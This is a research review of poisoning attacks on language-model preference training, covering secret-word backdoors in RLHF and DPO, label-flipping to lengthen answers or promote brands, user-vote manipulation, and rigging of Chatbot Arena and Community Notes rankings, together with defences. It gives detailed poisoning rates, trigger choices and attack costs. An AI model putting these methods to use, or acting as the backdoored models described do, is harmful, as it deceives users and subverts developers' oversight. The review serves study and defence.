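After 212 false pairs, the smaller model already preferred the harmful answer on most prompts that contained the trigger word, since its accuracy on them was below the 50% expected from guessing. Poisoning more than 5% of the pairs lowered accuracy little further, because a model that is right 73% of the time would still score 27% if it reversed every judgment. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a developer's usual tests would not have revealed the poisoning. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well.

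Rando and Tramèr tested the chatbot on 224 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger word, and used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. The universal backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned 5% of the pairs, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model, and it was stronger at 10%. The threshold was about the same for both sizes of chatbot.

Poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder lowered the threshold to 3%, but the resulting backdoor worked on that topic and carried over poorly to others. Running PPO over the data twice also lowered the threshold to 3%, although the backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%.

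These chatbots were crude by commercial standards. In the paper's sample answers, an unpoisoned chatbot often answered harmful requests with "Sorry, what?", and chatbots trained on 10% poisoned data answered several ordinary harmful requests with only an ellipsis. The average safety score stayed level, possibly because a reward model can rate an ellipsis as harmless, but anyone reading the answers would have noticed the ellipses.

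### Why the chatbot was harder to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack. They attribute this partly to the attacker's lack of direct influence on PPO, the last stage of training. The annotator labels only the recorded pairs, but the chatbot writes new answers during PPO. A poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only after the chatbot has produced one in response to a prompt with the secret word. More planted prompts give the chatbot more chances to do so and make the reward model more confident in its mistake.

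They also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because it has to work with annotators who often disagree. This hypothesis fits their results less well. The reward model is the part that learns from the annotators' labels, so a tolerance for noise should have protected it, yet it failed at 0.5%.

PPO made the backdoor harder to install, but once installed, it worked on a wider range of topics. When Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, the secret word did not produce harmful answers on new topics, even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

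The experiment also favours the attacker by assuming that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during PPO and that nobody checks the labels. Rando and Tramèr say both assumptions hold in the pipeline that Bai and colleagues described, but they still think an attacker might find a 5% poisoning rate impractical.

### Longer answers, free advertising and one chosen reply

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who wants to make a chatbot's answers longer rather than dangerous. Longer answers cost customers more because AI companies usually charge by length. The attacker can only swap the labels that record which of two answers people preferred. The paper's method, RankPoison, finds pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, skips those where a swap would most damage the model's safety training, and swaps the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest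 difference in length.

By swapping 5% of the labels, RankPoison made a 7-billion-parameter Llama chatbot write a longer answer than its clean counterpart on 73% of prompts. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments). Random swaps among pairs in which the shorter answer had won produced longer answers on 57% of prompts. RankPoison also increased the share of harmful answers less, from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random swaps. But it needs access to the whole dataset, and 5% of that is about 16,500 labels, so the attacker resembles a corrupt data supplier more than an annotator.

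Tom, the diet-pill seller in the earlier example, is more like the attacker in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The study planted pairs in which the preferred answer gave a favorable or unfavorable view of a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. A language model had rewritten good honest answers to include the target, so the planted answers closely resembled real ones. The study added 3,500 pairs to a dataset built from 349,000 comparisons of Reddit posts (1%) and 2,000 pairs to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons (4.6%).

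Instead of PPO, the experiment used a simpler method, in which the chatbot generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment met the researchers' standard for success, which required the desired mention to appear in at least 10% of answers and to be trending upward.

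Many of the positive campaigns were too obvious to be useful, since a developer could hardly overlook their effects. With Anthropic's data, all six targets, including Pfizer, received favourable mentions on at least 95% of test prompts, even irrelevant ones. Negative campaigns were generally weaker, and in five cases the desired criticism appeared in at most 3% of answers.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests the narrowest goal, which is to make the model favour or reject one particular answer. Swapping about 90 labels (0.3%) in a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs was enough to move the reward model's lowest-ranked answer to the top or its highest-ranked answer to the bottom. In a test of full RLHF, swapping 1% of the labels made the chatbot choose a target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%.

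So few labels were enough because the dataset contains many near-identical answers, and swapping the labels on answers similar to the target also affects the target. More varied data would give an attacker fewer similar answers to use. The language-model result also comes from a single training run. When Wu and colleagues applied similar attacks to simulated robots, two of the three succeeded only just over 50% of the time, even with 10% of the labels swapped.

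### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reinforcement learning stage that protected Rando and Tramèr's chatbot, so the attack does not depend on the chatbot writing a harmful answer during training.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the secret-word attack on three 7-billion-parameter models with the same Anthropic data. The attack still required poisoning 4% to 5% of the dataset when the pairs were chosen at random. An attacker who first trained a clean copy of the model and poisoned only the pairs that influenced it most needed about 0.5%, or 212 pairs.

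The 0.5% figure depends on how long training lasts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After two passes through data with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, the rating was 2.09 for selected pairs, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. After five passes, the ratings were 3.42 and 2.26. Poisoning a random 4% led to a rating of 3.43.

An ordinary annotator would also struggle to find the influential pairs, because they differ between models. The lists for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's list had almost nothing in common with either. A contributor who does not know which model the developer will train is therefore closer to an attacker who picks pairs at random.

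In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared many models under the same attack. They altered 3% of Anthropic's preference pairs so that, after a trigger phrase, the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They trained each model on the data with DPO and measured how much more often it mentioned the target after the trigger. In an updated set of 22 models, the increase, averaged across targets, ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 82 points.

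Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 31 points with 7 billion parameters, 78 with 14 billion and 54 with 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points with 7 billion parameters to 12 with 13 billion. The effect also varied by target within a single model. After the trigger, Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often, but Tesla only 4 points more often.

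A developer who finds one trigger may not have found them all. In another *PoisonBench* test, prompts included the current year, and the researchers swapped labels only for 2024 and 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was 63 with 2022 in the prompt and 27 with 2024. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which never appeared in training. *GREAT* (2025) describes another RLHF backdoor designed to respond to triggers absent from the planted data.

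A model can also learn a planted preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs led a Qwen model to assign the higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer on 99.6% of test pairs, up from 1.3%. The model produced such answers much less often when it wrote its own replies. DPO teaches a model to rate one answer above another, which does not necessarily make the favoured answer likely. An auditor who checks only how a model ranks answers could therefore overstate the practical danger.

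### Poisoning two stages at once

The experiments above differ in whether the attacker also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning each stage separately and in combination. They used a Llama 3 model and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples that taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

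Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) made the models obey more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Later training on clean preference data, with either PPO or DPO, cut that rate to nearly zero. Poisoned preference data could bring the backdoor back after it seemed to have gone.

With DPO, an attack that poisoned 1.5% of the preference pairs and none of the fine-tuning data succeeded 92.8% of the time. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples raised the success rate to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe these budgets as equal because both add up to 1.5%, but the two datasets differ greatly in size. The first attack required about 640 false pairs, while the second required about 425 pairs and 22 refusal examples.

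With PPO, the attack required poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference pairs. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs alone produced almost no harmful answers. Also poisoning the fine-tuning data made the attack work on the larger models but not on the smallest.

This finding is in tension with Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold. They included the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning "out of simplicity" but reported that the attack also works when the data is left out of that stage. The two teams used different models and measures of success, so the disagreement remains open. If Sanderson and colleagues' result is more typical, a contributor who supplies only preference labels is less dangerous to a PPO-trained chatbot than the 5% figure implies. But some developers reuse preferred answers as fine-tuning examples, in which case a single planted pair reaches both stages.

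Attackers at different training stages also seem to need a shared trigger. Sanderson and colleagues simulated two strangers who each chose their own trigger phrase, one poisoning the fine-tuning data and the other the preference data. After PPO, the first phrase had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. The poisoning rates were lower in this test, at 1% and 3%, which may explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that several saboteurs who never communicate are much less dangerous than a colluding group or one person with several accounts.

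### One user with prompts and votes

Unlike paid annotators, ordinary chatbot users can give feedback without joining a project. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined what such a user could do with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This attacker can write prompts and vote on the chatbot's answers but cannot write the answers, so they write prompts that sometimes produce the desired false statement and vote for it when it appears.

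The researchers first measured what an attacker with direct access to the training data could achieve. They mixed 200 planted examples into a set of 2,000 and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with a method that learns from individual up and down votes. Zephyr then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

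Hillel and colleagues then removed the direct access. Using only prompts and votes, the simulated user still taught the model invented facts, made it write less secure code and planted false financial news. They report that hundreds of interactions were enough for the false content to appear in responses to prompts unlike those used in the attack, and that the attack also worked with DPO. These experiments changed what the model stated as fact, although many people had assumed that preference training mainly changes a chatbot's tone and manners.

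The experiment used small models and simulated votes, and the attacker supplied a large share of the 2,000 examples. If an attack needed 10% of the data and a commercial developer trained on a million votes, the attacker would need 100,000 votes, far more than one person could plausibly cast from one account. But if a few hundred votes were enough regardless of the number of honest votes, a single user could cast them in a few days.

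### Why the thresholds differ

The table sets out the main results. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Experiment | Model and training | Goal | Attacker's powers | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B, PPO | Obey harmful requests after a secret word | Writes prompts and labels answers | 5% | Backdoor works on all topics |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 7B, PPO | Longer answers | Swaps labels, sees whole dataset | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
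| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, best of 32 answers | Praise or criticise a target | Adds pairs and fine-tuning examples | 1% and 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 7B, RLHF | Promote one answer | Swaps labels, sees dataset | 1% | Target chosen 93% of the time |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Obey harmful requests after a secret word | Picks pairs with a trained copy of the model | 0.5% | Similar harm to 4% at random |
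| Fu and colleagues | 22 models up to 32B, DPO | Mention a target after a trigger | Rewrites preferred answers | 3% | Mentions rise by 1 to 82 points |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, DPO | Obey harmful requests after a phrase | Poisons two stages | 0.5% of refusals, 1% of pairs | 100% success |
| Hillel and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, single votes | State a false fact | Writes training examples | 10% | False fact chosen 97% of the time |

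Much of the variation arises because the researchers defined success differently. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted a mention in 10% of answers as success, whereas Sanderson and colleagues inspected answers by hand for compliance with harmful requests. A 1% threshold for one goal and a 5% threshold for another therefore do not show that the second model was five times as robust.

An attack with a narrow goal needs less poisoned data because fewer honest examples contradict it. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had to work on every kind of harmful request, while Wu and colleagues only had to promote one answer.

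Triggers help for the same reason. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, swapping a carefully chosen 25% of them had about the same effect as swapping 50% at random. The choice of trigger word also matters. In *PoisonBench*, Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla 97 percentage points more often after "SUDO" but only 7 points more often after "please". Honest prompts often contain "please", so training on the clean data weakens the link between that word and Tesla. Clean data don't weaken the link for an odd word, but a person reading the data is more likely to notice the word.

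Small differences in the poisoning rate can have large effects. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted this formula, in which f is how often the model mentions Tesla after the trigger and r is the poisoning rate:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the formula gives mentions in about 0.3% of answers. At 3% it gives 4%, and at 5% it gives 79%. For this combination, the effect is almost zero at low rates and then rises steeply, which conflicts with Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. An experiment that stops at 3% could therefore report that a model is robust when it would fail at 5%.

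*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce the number of swapped labels in an existing attack while producing the same reward model. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, because many different sets of swaps then have the same effect. The method requires access to the labelled dataset, so it helps an insider or a data supplier more than an annotator who sees a few hundred pairs. Attacks may still improve in this way, so published thresholds are better read as what one attack needed than as the least that any attack would need.

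### Whether the number or the share matters

Collecting more honest data protects against poisoning if an attack needs a fixed share of the dataset, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples.

In pretraining, when a model learns from vast amounts of text before any preference training, a poisoning attack's success seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of documents in every case. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share it required was about 43 times smaller. They found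 the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Hillel and colleagues cite this result as a reason to think that attacks through user feedback may not get harder as datasets grow. But a model learns differently from an up or down vote than from a document it is trained to reproduce, and the pretraining experiments did not include votes.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate seems to matter more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. In their two-pass attack at a 3% poisoning rate, the chatbot trained twice on about 1,280 poisoned prompts, for about 2,550 exposures. The one-pass attack at 5% involved only about 2,130 exposures but produced a stronger backdoor. The comparison is only suggestive, because training twice on the same prompt may teach a model less than training on two different ones.

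Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more may depend on the training stage. Under the theoretical bounds discussed earlier, adding honest pairs does not weaken an attack tied to a phrase that those pairs never contain, so the number of poisoned pairs should matter more for a reward model. During PPO, the share of poisoned prompts determines how often the chatbot can earn a reward for obeying the secret word, while on the other prompts it is still rewarded for refusing.

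For preference data, it is still unknown whether an attack's success depends on the share of planted pairs or on their number, because the experiments described here varied the share within a dataset of fixed size, which changes both. A direct test would keep the number of planted pairs at, say, 500 and increase the honest pairs from 10,000 to a million. If an attack needs a 5% share, an attacker facing a million pairs would need 50,000 false ones and probably a large set of accounts. If it needs only a fixed number, the about 2,130 pairs that worked for Rando and Tramèr would still be enough.

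### Needless refusals and safety classifiers

Planted data can also make a chatbot less useful. Baumgärtner and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Shu and colleagues in which poisoned fine-tuning data made a model refuse to answer questions on certain topics. The attacker in that experiment wrote example answers for the model to imitate, and people who only compare answers have no way to do that.

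In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that rates answers on several qualities, by adding a trigger and swapping the labels for one quality. When they targeted helpfulness, the models' scores fell by 21 to 58 points with the trigger and hardly changed without it. For comparison, Llama 3 8B normally scored about 63. Truthfulness and honesty were harder to damage. The test shows that a few swapped labels can make a chatbot less helpful when the trigger appears, but not that they make it decline innocent requests, since an unhelpful answer is not necessarily a refusal.

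Developers also use red-team data to train classifiers that detect harmful text. None of the experiments above poisoned a safety classifier, but Rando and Tramèr's reward model similarly ranked answers by how harmful they were. A classifier can block or release an answer directly, without a further stage of training that might weaken the effect of the poisoning. The 0.5% poisoning rate that corrupted the reward model is therefore probably a better guide to the risk for classifiers than the 5% that corrupted the chatbot.

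### What 5% would have meant for Anthropic's red team

A few people could have supplied 5% of the conversations in Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset, a share of a dataset that Rando and Tramèr doubted an attacker could supply. The dataset has 38,961 conversations, so 5% is about 1,950, or 390 paid tasks on Mechanical Turk. The attackers would have earned roughly $2,900 to $3,700 for these tasks at Anthropic's rates.

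That is the output of about three of the 50 or so busiest workers. The same arithmetic gives these figures for other thresholds:

| Share of conversations | Result at this share in experiments | Conversations | Paid tasks | Attacker's earnings | Equivalent number of prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Corrupted reward model | 195 | 39 | $290–370 | 0.3 |
| 1.5% | Backdoor with DPO | 584 | 117 | $880–1,110 | 0.9 |
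| 3% | Backdoor on one topic with PPO | 1,169 | 234 | $1,750–2,220 | 1.9 |
| 5% | Universal backdoor with PPO | 1,948 | 390 | $2,900–3,700 | 3.1 |

One prolific worker could therefore have supplied enough data to corrupt a reward model without doing a noticeably unusual volume of work. The universal backdoor would have required three workers to agree on a secret word, or one person to run three busy accounts. In Bai and colleagues' more concentrated pool, where the top 20 workers supplied an average of about 4% each, someone only slightly busier than that average could have reached 5% alone.

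These figures show how much effort such an attack would have taken, but not whether it would have worked. Rando and Tramèr spread their false labels across conversations written by hundreds of workers, but three people writing nearly 2,000 prompts would probably repeat themselves, which could make the backdoor narrower and easier to spot. They would also have had to put the same odd word into every prompt, and Bai and colleagues, who were reading their most prolific workers' conversations, would almost certainly have noticed it. An ordinary phrase would have attracted less attention, but the *PoisonBench* results suggest it might also have worked less well.

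A live attacker can also choose only among the answers the model gives. Rando and Tramèr used recorded pairs in which workers had already judged one answer more harmful, but a contributor facing a well-trained chatbot may see two refusals and have nothing harmful to reward. Hillel and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their prompts could reliably draw out a mix of honest and planted answers, including from GPT-5. However, making a model repeat an invented fact is easier than making it help with a crime.

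### What the simulations leave out

Most of these experiments trained on the poisoned data without any quality control. The few simple checks researchers tried had mixed results. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs that the reward model fit worst. This reduced the share of prompts with longer answers from 73% to 65% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%, presumably because some of the discarded pairs were honestly labeled and useful. None of the experiments simulated a project whose staff read the busiest contributors' work, compare several people's labels on the same pair and ban accounts during the project.

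The simulations also used fixed datasets, whereas developers often collect preference data in rounds and retrain the model between them. In a new round, honest raters would mark down strange answers that a damaged model gave to ordinary prompts. They would never see the backdoor because they would not use the secret trigger word, but their ratings could still weaken it. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training suppressed a backdoor even though the clean prompts lacked the trigger. However, an attacker who stayed for the next round could reinforce the backdoor.

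Results from models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters may not carry over to commercial models, and model size had no consistent effect in the experiments. Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack on PPO failed only on their smallest model, which is weak evidence that larger models might learn a secret rule from fewer examples. But larger models might also have stronger safety habits that a few false labels could not overcome.

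Commercial developers also combine data from many sources, which lowers any one contributor's share. Red-team comparisons made up about half of Bai and colleagues' core dataset, so 5% of those comparisons was about 2.4% of the whole. Rando and Tramèr added the helpfulness data in an attack with a 3% poisoning rate, which did not help the backdoor spread, but they did not test how much a larger mixture would dilute a successful attack.

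Sourcing the fine-tuning data and the reward model's training data separately may protect a developer better than mixing the sources. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned chatbots' fine-tuning data and had a clean reward model choose among the chatbots' answers. The reward model rarely picked the planted answers until they made up most of the chatbots' output. With separate sources, an attacker would have to get into both datasets.

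Some newer training methods use no preference labels. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, a developer can reward a model for answers that a fixed rule can verify, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no human preferences to poison. But the training tasks can still come from outsiders. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a small amount of poisoned data to such tasks was enough to plant a trigger that switched off a model's safety training.

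## Simulated vote manipulation on public rating platforms

Most contributor pools for safety data are private, so outsiders cannot simulate an attack on one. Public rating sites are easier to study because anyone can vote on them and some operators publish their vote logs. Researchers can add false votes to a copy of a log and recalculate the results to find how many votes an attacker would need to change them.

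The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, which opened in May 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one, and then sees their names. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. In its FAQ, LMArena invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like.

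Some of these votes become preference data. Arena (2026) publishes a fraction of its data and shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised to release every vote behind the leaderboard from July 2025. Open data let outsiders audit the ranking, but they also let attackers practise on past votes.

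A false vote could therefore raise a model's ranking and also skew a model later trained on the data. The simulations described here recalculated rankings and did not train models on the rigged votes.

### Recognising an anonymous model

Someone who wants to promote a particular model has to know which answer it wrote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this is easy to find out. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, it could tell most target models from the others more than 95% of the time. Answer length alone gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

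One simulated attack used an offline copy of Chatbot Arena with about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker identified models with 95% accuracy, voted when the target model appeared to be present, and otherwise left the conversation without voting.

| Target's move | False votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
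| 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed about 65 conversations per vote because the site had well over a hundred models and drew each pair almost at random. An operator who looked only at votes would see a few hundred suspicious ones, but logging every conversation would reveal tens of thousands of suspicious conversations.

Models with few votes were easier to move in the rankings. To lift the second-placed model to first, the attacker cast false votes equal to about 3.5% of the votes that model already had. Arena lists a new model after its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes. An attacker would need fewer votes to move a new model, however many votes the whole site has collected, and might also encounter it more often, because Arena may show new models more than others.

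Huang and colleagues point out that a developer promoting its own model could identify the model's answers from its server logs, without a classifier.

### Voting on matches between other models

The simulated attacker above wasted almost every conversation. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can use those conversations, because Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another and a vote can help a model that is not in the match. Suppose the target is just behind a rival whose score comes largely from wins over model C. If the attacker votes against C in a match with model D, C's score falls. The rival's wins over C then count for less, so the rival's score falls too.

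Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. They added 20,000 rigged votes to promote models that started, on average, around 92nd place. Voting strategically in every match raised the target model by about ten places, while rigging only the target's own matches raised it by about four. Strategic voting raised the target by five or six places even when the target never appeared in a match.

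Honest votes cast during the attack did little to weaken it. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary votes, the gain in rank shrank by about one place at most. The gain fell more, to between four and six places, when the attacker could not identify the models in half the matches.

Min and colleagues write that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking, but their main results use 20,000, or about 1.2% of the log. They count every match as a vote, even when the attacker abstains, so their 20,000 is comparable to Huang and colleagues' tens of thousands of conversations, not to the 696 votes in the table.

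Careless voters can also distort a ranking. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model's rank can shift by up to five places if 10% of votes are adversarial or low-quality.

### Better detectors and fragile rankings

In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) replaced the word-counting classifier with a language model that they trained to recognise one target's style. Given two answers to an Arena user's question, it picked out the target's answer 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the target.

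Near the top of the ranking, this extra accuracy made little difference. To move OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first, a simulated attacker needed 22,200 conversations with the new detector and 21,800 with an older method based on word frequencies. How the attacker voted mattered much more. An attacker who voted only for o3 needed 45,800 conversations, about twice as many as one who also voted against the three leading models. However, adding votes against those models raised the number of false votes from 1,618 to 3,066, which would give the site more evidence of the attack. Cho and Kim warn that their figures show relative risk, not the cost of an attack on the live site.

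A few votes can also be enough to change a close ranking. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest changes that would put a different model first. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough.

Those figures overstate what a visitor could do. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the most influential votes from the whole dataset, but a visitor cannot change other people's votes or choose which models to compare. Such a small change can also reorder only models that are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes, on average, to make the new order clear after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Attackers would gain less from a handful of votes if the operator published close models as tied.

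MT-Bench, a smaller set of 3,355 expert comparisons, had the most stable first place among the language-model datasets. Changing its leader required reversing 46 comparisons, or 1.4% of the data. The experts may have voted more consistently than the public, but a wider gap between the top two models would also explain the stability.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three ways of promoting a model on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. The first was strategic voting on every match, as in Min and colleagues' study. With up to 10,000 extra votes, this raised some models by as many as 20 places and 23 of the 55 by more than ten. Under a simpler rule, the attacker needs to recognise only the target model and votes for the worse answer when the target is absent. This raised models by up to 15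 places.

In strategic prompting, the attacker picks a subject or language in which the target model does well, asks only questions of that kind and votes honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when Fleisig and colleagues added comparisons in Hungarian, and another rose from 38th to 23rd with comparisons in Croatian. As few as 500 well-chosen prompts changed some models' ranks. An operator would easily notice Hungarian prompts, but selecting prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content worked almost as well.

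In strategic nomination, someone enters extra models to change how existing ones rank. Fleisig and colleagues explain this with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Earlier researchers had shown that Bradley-Terry scoring implicitly produces the same kind of ranking.

Suppose five voters rank the candidates, and each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Three voters prefer B to A, so B wins by three points to two. Someone then enters C, a weaker relative of A. B's three supporters rank the candidates B, A, C, while A's two supporters rank them A, C, B. A now wins by seven points to six, although three of the five voters still prefer B to A.

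Adding ten copies of a suitable model raised one target from 19th to fourth place, but most gains were between one and seven places. Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places. Only someone who can submit models can manipulate rankings by adding them, but ordinary entries have a similar effect. One developer's models already shifted some unrelated models by up to four places.

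These results come from a leaderboard much smaller than Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes. Fleisig and colleagues caution that an attacker would need more manipulated votes there. They tested datasets from a quarter to twice the size of the original and found that the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion. On the original dataset, gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. At the same rate, those gains would take up to 100,000 votes on the text ranking, and the 10,000-vote attack would take 500,000. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Arena's rankings for code and search have closer to 100,000 votes, so the original results are a better guide to those.

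### Arena's countermeasures

Huang and colleagues told the site's operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes if an answer mentioned a model's name, which blocked attackers who asked a chatbot what it was. The operators were adding logins and further tests to tell people from bots.

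To compare defences, Huang and colleagues divided the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (conversations × price per conversation) + cost of the detector

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and the only substantial cost is the detector, at about $440. If the site limited each account to 100 conversations, the 45,000 conversations needed to move a model from second to first would require 450 accounts, which would cost $1,350 at $3 each.

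If a platform ignored repeated prompts, an attack could cost much more. Huang and colleagues' classifier needed separate training for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, so 45,000 different prompts would cost about $99,000. But Min and colleagues' classifier also recognised models from their answers to prompts it had not seen in training, so an attacker with a similar classifier could avoid most of this cost.

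The operators can also compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users. This test caught simulated attackers who voted at random in matches without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking in them. Huang and colleagues suggested showing each user a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

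Min and colleagues tested a filter that discarded votes against any model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning the matchup. The attacker still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes. If 25% of people prefer the weaker model's answers, none of their votes count and the stronger model seems to win every time.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a defense against strategic nomination that changes the scoring formula to give more weight to wins by highly ranked models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. They propose countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally, so that a large number of Hungarian questions would count only as much as any other group.

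None of these measures would stop an attacker who hired enough real people. Huang and colleagues concede that preventing this would be almost impossible, so they judge a defence by how much it raises the cost of an attack.

### A disputed claim about betting

People can bet on which company's model will lead the ranking, so even someone with no connection to a developer can profit from false votes. In early 2025, an anonymous internet user claimed to have rigged votes on the site to win such bets. The original post is gone, but commenters in the surviving discussion of it put the winnings at $10,000 or $15,000.

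The operators disputed the claim, saying that the site had several layers of protection and might discard an attacker's votes without the attacker noticing. Critics in the discussion replied that the operators had not said whether they had blocked this person.

Nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter. Even if the bets paid off, the favoured model might have won without help. The site's operators could check their logs to see whether the votes were cast and counted, but outsiders do not have those logs. In a note in Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper, the operators say they are not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking.

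### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has a different defence against organised voting. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, studied the formula behind this rule:

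predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system learns all these numbers from past ratings. Viewpoint is a position on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. A note must have a quality score above 0.40 to appear.

A simplified example shows why one-sided support is not enough. Raters sit on a scale from left to right, and "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If every rater on the left gives a note 1 and every equally distant rater on the right gives it 0, a straight line through these ratings has a height of 0.5 at the centre, which represents the note's quality. The line does not move if a thousand more people on the left give the note 1, although they would have decided the result under majority voting.

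The rule therefore stops a crowd of like-minded people, or one person with many similar accounts, from deciding the outcome by numbers alone. But it estimates raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings, so an attacker can have some accounts rate like left-wing users and others like right-wing users, then have them all praise the same note.

Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack on X's published data, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They gave each of 100 fake accounts a target viewpoint and had it rate 100 existing notes accordingly. The accounts ended up spread across most of the range that real users occupy.

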